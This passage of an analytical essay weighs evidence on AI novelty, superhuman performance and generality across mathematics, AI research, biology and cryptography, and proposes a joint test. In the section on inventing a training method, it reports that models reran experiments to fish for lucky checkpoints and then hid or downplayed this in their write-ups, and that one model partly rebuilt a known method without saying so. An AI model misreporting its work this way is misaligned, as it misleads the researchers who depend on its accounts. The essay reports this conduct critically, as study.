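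A different style could still matter for generality. If AI succeeds by applying far more known techniques than a person could remember, it may be using breadth of knowledge where people use deep understanding. That would explain why the Riemann proof uses so much existing theory. It would not make the performance narrow, because knowing which of thousands of techniques fit together is a large part of mathematical skill.

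### The three properties within mathematics

Novelty is the clearest of the three criteria. Mathematicians had sought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and an earlier one could hardly have gone unnoticed. Solutions to obscure Erdős problems, by contrast, sometimes turned up in old papers. Some of the 372 October results may also turn out to be rediscoveries, but the famous ones almost certainly are not.

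The results are also superhuman if the baseline is everything mathematicians had achieved without AI. Alpöge and Claude passed that baseline together with the Riemann proof. For most of the October results, the model passed it alone, though it did not choose the problems. Selective reporting is a weaker objection than it was in May, partly because OpenAI gave the number of attempts and partly because nobody had to search for a flattering problem in November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The model still failed to produce a result on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so these results don't show that AI is better at every part of mathematics.

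There is also good evidence of generality within mathematics. A single OpenAI model obtained results in most broad areas of mathematics. Tao's first impression was that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme. Arithmetic geometry applies geometry to questions about whole numbers, and the Langlands programme is a network of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to the study of symmetry. Using both in one argument is much better evidence of connected understanding than a set of unrelated test scores.

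On the same-performance reading, the Riemann proof's weakness is that an expert guided it, although it combines distant ideas at a very high level. Most of the October results needed no such guidance, but each shows less breadth on its own. The 2025 claim fails for mathematics unless both weaknesses are disqualifying, and the unit distance disproof had neither. However, a perfect number theorist could be hopeless at biology, so even the Riemann hypothesis is the wrong test if "general" means an understanding that also applies outside mathematics.

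## The same models outside mathematics

A model that proves theorems about prime numbers might still be bad at biology. Researchers now also use the general-purpose models that succeeded in mathematics for AI research, biology and cryptography, which provides some evidence of how well they do there. In most of this work, no program like Lean can certify an answer, so people have to judge the result or run an experiment. The results from 2025 and 2026 are much more mixed than those in mathematics.

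### Inventing a training method

AI research ought to suit the models, because much of it is programming. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of post-training, which improves a language model after it has learned from text. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI training chips and no internet access.

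GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong older method. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but it doesn't account for Sol's method making training much slower. The method also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups overstated these results. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work behind their methods. A reader can check whether a proof is old by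 searching for it, but checking these write-ups would also have required examining the experiments.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. A shortage of ideas cannot be the whole problem, because the models also struggled to make a known idea work.

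SDPO is a strict baseline for this test because it is a human idea that succeeded, and many researchers who try to invent a training method never find one as good. The models did worse than the people who found SDPO, but the test covers only one invention and doesn't compare the models with a typical researcher given the same computing time.

### Two unpublished questions

A model can use a score to check its progress, but much research has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research of this kind, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives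 data unlike the data it was built to handle. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only a few practical matters. The authors still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They gave the papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, but objected more strongly to small, hand-picked datasets and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the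 original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five recurring faults. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, did not abandon dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions. The agent working on personas, for example, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

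The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and did not rethink the experiments. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

The experiment shows that the agents' work was well below the standard of a good conference paper, since the faults the reviewers found are specific enough for other experts to recognise. The agents had six days and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better in the same time. Two papers are also a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

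Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

### Scientists judge AI's ideas

A model that cannot finish a research project might still suggest good hypotheses for people to test. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle behind each paper and its background, but left out the authors' own hypotheses. They then asked 26 language models, seven reasoning models and 19 ordinary chat models, for hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who took part each rated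 five of the AI hypotheses about their own puzzle for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. The survey produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues found that the models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. When the human authors did propose one, in 90.6% of cases none of the models did. The chat models also tended to converge on similar ideas, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as those of the human authors.

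The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that seemed likely to be true or resembled their own work than ideas that seemed novel. In the statistical model, a point of probability counted about two and a half times as much as a point of novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses regardless of how they rated them. An AI model could therefore produce a novel and correct idea that nobody tests. The ratings were lowest in the social sciences, though the differences between fields were small.

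Automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the scientists. AI judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale and rated AI ideas as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and human ones 4.36. Bao and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist had rated as more novel. Most existing measures did little better than chance.

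The survey cannot show whether AI's ideas are superhuman, because the scientists did not rate human hypotheses alongside them and knew that the ideas came from AI. But it does show why an AI judge's praise is poor evidence of novelty. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers about them. Even the AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low.

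### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

The best-known AI hypothesis in biology came from Google's AI co-scientist. Google announced the system in February 2025 and built it on its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0. King describes it as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it about certain pieces of DNA that turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces travel between cells inside a shell like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It was unclear how the same DNA could get into such different species.

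Penadés's team had spent about ten years on the project and had an unpublished answer. The DNA makes its own shell but not the tail that a particle needs to enter a cell. The DNA uses tails from various phages, and because each kind of tail fits different bacteria, it can spread to new species. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first.

However, the system had also received the team's 2023 paper showing that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The remaining step was to suppose that they could use tails from phages of different species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything was already in print, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

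The hypothesis was useful and may have been originary, in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but it was not novel, because the biologists had it first. The co-scientist was superhuman at most in speed, and even that comparison is unfair to the biologists. Their ten years included finding the right question and doing the experiments that showed the answer was true, while the co-scientist started with a well-chosen question and produced only a hypothesis. This evidence is from early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

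### The attack on HAWK

Models have since made new discoveries that outsiders have tested. One of the two best validated in 2026 is in cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check that a message comes from its apparent sender. It was a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that resist quantum computers. HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. To find the key, an attacker must work out how to rotate one lattice onto another.

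In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that makes its keys easier to recover. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can use the symmetry to recover a key by finding shortest vectors (the smallest steps between points) in a lattice of about half the dimension. For HAWK-256, a small version, the estimated computation needed for an attack fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. Larger versions are also weaker than people believed, but attacking them is still impractical.

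The evidence that the attack works is unusually good. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, the code recovers keys from a weakened challenge version in a few hours, so anyone can check it. HAWK's designers, who had a strong reason to look for a mistake, confirmed the main finding and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026). Leiden University, where some of the designers work, also acknowledges the result in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

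The attack is novel, but people had come close. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry could halve HAWK's bits of security, but no one had found one that an attacker could obtain. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. In Gowers's terms, the remaining hint was probably short.

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack that Mythos Preview found and verified in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The person running the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The performance was superhuman compared with what reviewers had achieved, but two years is a short time, and it is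 unclear how many people had looked hard for this symmetry.

A second result from the same model was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and the version in question scrambles a message in ten rounds. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on a weakened seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, by Anthropic's estimate. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages. The model found the method in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Cryptography Engineering describes the result as a modest advance and questions whether the speedup is certain.

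Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports further successes on a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which no practical attack was known. Cryptography is close to mathematics, so these results extend the models' known range only a little.

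### Proteins in a test tube

The other well-validated discovery is in protein design, which is further from mathematics. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a virus. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed new binders for 15 targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

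The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models produced working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical of the field. Some bound several times more tightly than the best published design.

Adaptyv Bio concludes that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks. It sells this kind of testing and worked with Anthropic on the study, but it released the protein sequences and measurements, so others can repeat the tests. The typical success rate is an imperfect comparison because some targets are easier than others. A fairer test would give human experts the same 15 targets, software and number of attempts.

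It is also unclear how much of the skill is Claude's. Specialised programs can already design proteins and predict which will bind, though experts may spend days or weeks running them. Claude probably did much of the experts' work and left the detailed design to such programs. If so, the division of labour resembles that in AlphaEvolve, where a general-purpose model supplies the judgement and narrower tools do much of the work. The binders are new and potentially useful, but a protein that binds in a test tube is still far from a drug.

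Other laboratory results are less convincing as discoveries. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. Scientific American reports that the recipe cost about 40% less than an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. Finding it took more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, so the number of tests may explain much of the gain.

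In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. About 950 agents had searched a huge database of DNA, largely without human help. The company's own experts do not know what the system does (Bassi 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*), and the announcement caused controversy (Hunt 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The discovery may turn out to be important, but it is hard to call the system useful until someone finds out what it does.

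### Why checkable fields lead

The most common explanation for this pattern is that models do best where answers can be checked easily and exactly. In those fields, developers can train models with verifiable rewards, and users can discard failed attempts. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a check in mathematics or program search costs almost nothing, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

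There are at least three other explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, exact checking | Models will improve in any field that gets a good automatic checker |
| Too little trial elsewhere | Equal spending on other fields would bring similar discoveries from the same models |
| Slow experiments | Models already have good ideas, and faster laboratories would confirm many of them |
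| Missing creativity | Models will keep failing where a problem needs a new concept, even with a cheap checker |

Software security fits the first explanation well, because a program can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares rates of discovery across fields. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 publicly reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

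Many optimisation problems, such as making the chess program Stockfish stronger or training a small language model faster, also have automatic scores, but none of the seven optimisation series in the same comparison showed a clear acceleration. Some of these problems may have few easy gains left, and companies may keep their best improvements secret. The models also did badly on Epoch's invention test, even though it had a score. A score may help less when each test requires a long training run and the result depends partly on luck, which would explain why Sol and Fable 5 could mistake noise for progress, or pass it off as progress. Being able to check results easily therefore seems to be a large advantage, but it is not enough by itself.

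Too little effort could explain some of the difference. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its two main cryptographic attacks, over thirty times the model budget of each agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But those agents left more than half of their budget unspent, so more money alone would not have helped. They may have needed someone to push them to continue. When Anthropic first asked for a better attack on AES, Claude replied that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress after a researcher repeatedly told it to aim for something hard and worth publishing. The researcher gave no cryptographic advice in these messages, which suggests that some failures elsewhere come from giving up too early.

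Slow experiments must matter in biology. The search in the earlier example needs 15 improvements in a row, each found about once in a hundred tests, so it takes about 1,500 tests. Run one after another, these would take 25 hours at a minute each, but 86 years at three weeks each. A laboratory that runs 100 tests at once has a 63% chance of finding an improvement in each three-week round, so it needs about 24 rounds, or about 16 months. Automation can therefore remove most of the delay, but some remains because each improvement has to wait for the one before.

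Slow experiments are not the whole explanation, though, because models also do much worse in AI research than in mathematics, even though they can run AI experiments on a computer within hours or days. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had time for hundreds of experiments, but they mainly went wrong by choosing and interpreting them badly.

The explanation closest to Benson-Tilsen's own view is that the models lack creativity, and the evidence for it is mixed. Reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors. The agents that failed at AI research started with ideas much like those of the original researchers. Models that already knew about SDPO still could not match it. In these cases the models had ideas but lacked the judgement to tell which were worth pursuing, or the skill to make them work. But varied ideas are not necessarily good ones, and none of the discoveries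 described here contains a new concept comparable to natural selection or Kekulé's ring. The attack on HAWK relied on known tools. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had simply stuck with an early idea.

The evidence best fits a modified version of the first explanation. Models do well when each attempt gives a clear sign of whether it worked, and much worse when they have to judge that themselves. This limit may not be permanent. The small model that learned to predict scientists' ratings shows that training can capture some scientific taste, although a model that pleases scientists may not find the truth.

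These explanations also have different implications for generality. If models excel only where checkers have trained them, their proofs are little evidence of how well they understand biology. If laboratories are simply too slow, the models may already understand it. The most useful evidence is that Mythos Preview both broke HAWK and helped to design working proteins. If the same system did both, one general-purpose model has produced new results in two distant fields and has at least a reasonable claim to have outperformed experts in both. But both tasks had a clear test of success, and neither result seems to have needed an idea from the other field.

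## What evidence would show all three together

A system can score well for novelty, superhuman performance and generality without producing a single output that has all three. Suppose experts examine 100 outputs and judge 60 to be novel, 50 superhuman and 40 general. The number with all three properties could be anywhere from 0 to 40, since only 40 are general.

The number of outputs with all three properties can also be zero. Forty outputs are not novel, 50 are not superhuman and 60 are not general, which makes 150 shortcomings, enough for each of the 100 outputs to have at least one. For example, outputs 1 to 60 could be novel, 51 to 100 superhuman and 1 to 40 general.

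If the three shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the shortcomings add up to (1 - *a*) + (1 - *b*) + (1 - *c*), and the outputs without any make up at least the remainder. The joint share therefore lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* - 2) and min(*a*, *b*, *c*).

Three separate scores guarantee some overlap only if they add up to more than 200%. Three scores of 90%, for example, guarantee a joint share of at least 70%. Multiplying 60%, 50% and 40% gives 12%, but that is the joint share only if the properties occur independently, and Benson-Tilsen claims they do not.

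Somebody has to grade each output for all three properties, because even the rates for each pair don't show how often all three occur together. Imagine a system whose outputs fall into four equal groups: novel and superhuman, novel and general, superhuman and general, and none of these. Each property occurs in 50% of outputs and each pair in 25%, but no output has all three. A second system has all three properties in 25% of its outputs and exactly one in the rest, split equally among the three. Its rates for each property and each pair are the same as the first system's, but the two-of-three claim holds only for the first.

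### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Others had suggested similar tests. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed testing whether an AI with no human knowledge could work out from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the sun. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed a cut-off just before special relativity in 1905 and a committee to review the training.

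If a model trained only on material from 1911 or earlier produced general relativity, the theory would be original to the model but not novel, because Einstein had it first. It would be good evidence of generality, since the theory explains gravity with a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed for other reasons. Einstein took about eight years, so a model that needed a week would be superhuman at least in speed. That comparison slightly overstates the model's speed, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and the model would start with that part of the work done.

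Several groups have trained models on old text. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 22 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | 1905 | about 40 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 80 billion |
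| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |

The figures for TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), and those for GPT-1905 from its model card, *GPT-1905*. These models' achievements are far more modest than general relativity. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, GPT-1900 received extra training in explaining why the physics of its day could not account for certain observations, such as radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. However, the developer knew which observations would matter, while physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles.

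In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python programs. The models saw a few examples and had 100 tries at each problem. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie-1930 was given a program that encoded a simple cipher and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests some grasp of inverse operations.

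Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. When someone asked talkie-1930 who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his presidency. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cut-offs. By this measure, talkie-1930 does 41% worse on later text. A model can therefore predict later text poorly overall and still have learned particular facts from it.

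The biggest problem is the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less. If a model trained on that smaller set failed to find general relativity, it might simply be because it was much weaker than the models of late 2026.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests instead inventing a world with hidden laws and asking the AI to find them, which works with current models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) already tests models on altered physics, with prompts registered in advance. People could take the same test to provide a fair human baseline. But the laws of an invented world are of no use to anyone, so finding them would not be novel in Benson-Tilsen's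 sense.

### First Proof

First Proof uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. In February 2026 the organisers posted the first ten (*First Proof*, 2026), let anyone work on them for a week and then released the answers. They did not grade the entries, so the first batch has no official score, and they did not check how much people had helped. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company's staff sometimes suggested that its model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Google's system Aletheia gave no solution to four of the ten, as *RMA* (2026) notes.

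*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter design. Each contributor supplied a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and registered a statement about what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. Contributors could discuss the problems with AI only through a service that kept no data. The organisers ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them.

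Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the best system's score at six or seven. One system solved a problem about random heat flow that had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. Its proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem, although Guth had spent only about a third of his working time on it over two weeks. The time people needed was therefore a poor guide to which problems the systems could solve.

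The registered statements also provide evidence about generality. For a problem about weighted sums of random coin flips, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had written in advance that their main idea was to notice a link to a nearly 40-year-old conjecture in another area. A system called ProofCouncil used what was essentially a case of that conjecture without identifying it as one, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled the question for all sufficiently small probabilities. It did prove some other cases that the referees considered new.

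The third batch, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and gave negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. The scores are higher than in June, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because the problems and the marking changed.

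First Proof is strong evidence that AI can work out proofs it has not read. But the contributors had already found the results, so most successes were originary rather than novel. Nature judged that the systems in the second batch did not match top mathematicians. But no mathematician had tried the same ten problems in 24 hours, so the results cannot show whether the systems were superhuman or subhuman under those conditions.

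Open problems are a better test of novelty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 per problem. A solution had to be a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and published the success rate, which removes most of the doubt about selective reporting. They concede that a solution may have been in the training data.

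| Test | Novel | Superhuman | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 test | No, but originary | Compared with Einstein | Physics and geometry |
| First Proof | Mostly no, but originary | No human team to compare | Ten fields of mathematics |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes, if no earlier answer exists | Compared with past attempts | Mathematics only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Compared with fairly good players | Learning unfamiliar games |

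### A joint test

A test of all three properties could combine the best features of these designs.

1. **Register the problems.** Specialists in distant fields, such as number theory, protein design, economics and machine learning, submit useful problems that nobody has solved. They also state how they will grade the answers. The organisers then draw ten problems from each field at random.
2. **Fix one set of weights.** The same trained network must attempt every problem. ProofCouncil would not qualify, because it combines five models from three companies, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows.
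3. **Fix the budget.** The system gets, say, two weeks and $10,000 for each problem, including any laboratory work.
4. **Recruit expert teams.** Three teams attempt each problem with the same time, tools and laboratory budget. At least one includes someone from another field.
5. **Publish every attempt.** The record includes failures, costs and all messages from people to the system.
6. **Search for earlier answers.** Specialists and language models search the literature, and anyone who already had the answer has six months to come forward. The search should ignore work that appeared after the test, as Porto's program does when it compares papers.
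7. **Alter each solved problem.** Specialists write four new versions that change an important assumption. The system must adapt its solution or show why it no longer works.

The last step needs full answers. If the system only had to say whether the result still held, it would have a 31% chance of getting at least three of four right by guessing.

An answer would count as a joint success if it worked, nobody found an earlier one, and none of the three teams did as well. The system would also have to solve at least three of the four altered versions, and judges who did not know who wrote the answer would have to agree that it depended on an idea from another field. To pass the test, a system would need at least two joint successes in each of two distant fields.

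Suppose a system gets these results, where each column counts only answers that also met the conditions to its left:

| Field | Problems | Solved | No earlier answer | Better than every team | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Protein design | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Economics | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine learning | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

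The system has four joint successes, or 10% of the problems, but it fails because only one success is outside number theory. One more success in protein design would be enough for it to pass.

One genuine joint success would refute the two-of-three claim on the same-performance reading. The rule requires more because the graders can make mistakes. Suppose each apparent success has a 20% chance of being false, perhaps because nobody found a relevant paper. With two apparent successes in each of two fields, and independent mistakes, there is a 92% chance that both fields have at least one genuine success.

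A failure would be harder to interpret. A system that has joint success on 5% of problems in the long run would still have none in a set of 40 about 13% of the time. The test would need 59 problems to bring that chance below 5%. The rule is also strict about generality, since a system might understand several fields well but need only one of them to solve a problem.

Human labor would be the main expense. If three teams of three people spent two weeks on each of 40 problems, the work would take 720 person-weeks, or more than 14 working years. First Proof avoided this work by using problems that people had already solved.

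### How the test could mislead

Answers can leak to a model through training data, web searches or a contributor's conversation with a chatbot. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) recommends testing on material from after the model's training. Freezing the weights before anyone submits a problem would help, but web access could still expose the model to a new paper. *PACE* (2026) describes a benchmark whose proof-reconstruction tasks allow only papers with a verified date before the cut-off. Neither precaution helps if specialists have already mentioned an idea in lecture notes.

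The choice of problems could favour machines. First Proof selected questions that a language model could understand and that had short proofs, which excludes research where the hard part is deciding what to ask. It also tested the candidate problems on several models beforehand and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from the literature. None of those models could solve the remaining ten, so this screening worked against AI. Drawing problems at random from a large pool would reduce both biases, but only if the specialists had not written the whole pool with machines in mind.

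Prompts can contain hints. For example, "Prove that" reveals which answer is right. One problem in First Proof's second batch was to determine whether a certain mathematical structure existed. It did, but Princeton's system, Momus, tried to prove that it did not. If the problem had been to find an example, Momus would have avoided that mistake. Someone who writes a prompt for the 1911 test knows what Einstein found and may mention the right puzzle without meaning to. The prompts should therefore be written by people who do not know the answer, which is easy to arrange for open problems but nearly impossible for general relativity.

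A weak human baseline can make an ordinary performance look superhuman. The contributors of that problem needed several days to find their example, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could do it in a few hours. A single team may also fail through bad luck. If a suitable team has a 50% chance of solving a problem in two weeks, one team will fail half the time, while three independent teams will all fail only 12.5% of the time. The organisers also have to decide whether the teams may use AI, since banning it takes away tools that many researchers now use every day, and allowing it means the baseline is no longer purely human.

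Judges may also call a solution obvious once they have read it, but statements made in advance make this harder. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a problem about Möbius bands (loops of paper with a half twist), wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". The systems that solved his problem adapted his own published proof, so none met that standard. The contributors of another problem put the chance that an advanced AI would give a clear and correct verification at 40% to 50%. If experts recorded such a forecast for every problem, the organisers could count how often a system solved a problem the experts had expected it to fail. These forecasts would measure surprise more directly than an estimate of hint length made afterwards.

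Judges may also have a conflict of interest. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that AI companies helped to fund First Proof, and that some of the money went to the referees as research grants. Abouzaid and colleagues reply in effect that the donations were unrestricted and did not pay the editorial board. Blind grading prevents referees from favouring one company, but not from favouring AI in general. Mixing the human teams' answers with the machines' would help to prevent this second bias, if the referees could not tell them apart by style.

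### Disagreements the test could settle

The test could show whether models do well only where a computer can check the answer. If the same model, with its weights unchanged, solved many problems in number theory and none in economics, even though human teams found the two sets equally hard, that would support this explanation. The test could also show how much a model can do without an expert's guidance, which Alpöge and Claude's joint proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves open. Finally, it could show whether the model's solutions still hold under different assumptions.

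Some claims about creativity are partly testable. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reports an argument by Zahavy that language models cannot make a leap like Einstein's, because they manipulate words about the physical world without bodily experience of it. If so, they should fail in invented worlds whose laws require a new concept. If a model succeeded, a critic could give up the claim, or could keep it by replying that the concept was not really new, which would make the disagreement about the definition of "new".

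No result could settle how strictly to define the three properties. In the example, someone who did not require an idea from another field might count six joint successes instead of four, while someone who accepted only what Boden calls transformation might count none. The organisers should therefore publish separate grades for each condition so that readers can apply their own definitions. They could also ask critics and enthusiasts to write down, before the test starts, which results would change their minds.

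## What the answer implies for timeline forecasts

The two-of-three claim is part of a wider disagreement about timelines, or when much more powerful AI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen expects a long wait because he thinks AI lacks the creativity that a powerful mind would need. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken that argument. How much they should change a forecast depends mainly on how well success in mathematics predicts success in AI research, since AI that could improve itself might advance very quickly.

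### The argument from missing creativity

In the 2025 debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the reasoning he thinks lies behind short timelines: AI does much worse on truly novel tasks, but the range of tasks it can perform keeps growing, so it will soon include those as well. He asks what justifies this induction. The range may grow without AI getting any better at novel tasks, just as a cook who knows a thousand recipes by heart may learn another thousand without getting any better at inventing dishes.

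His own argument has five steps:

1. A general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. Computers do not contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge.
3. Evolution found the ideas through an enormous search, in which whole lifetimes supplied the feedback. People have found few of them.
4. The performance of current AI is not strong evidence that it contains them. It does badly on novel tasks, needs far more data than people do, and achieves much less than a person with the same knowledge could.
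5. Without such evidence, a forecast should be spread over many decades.

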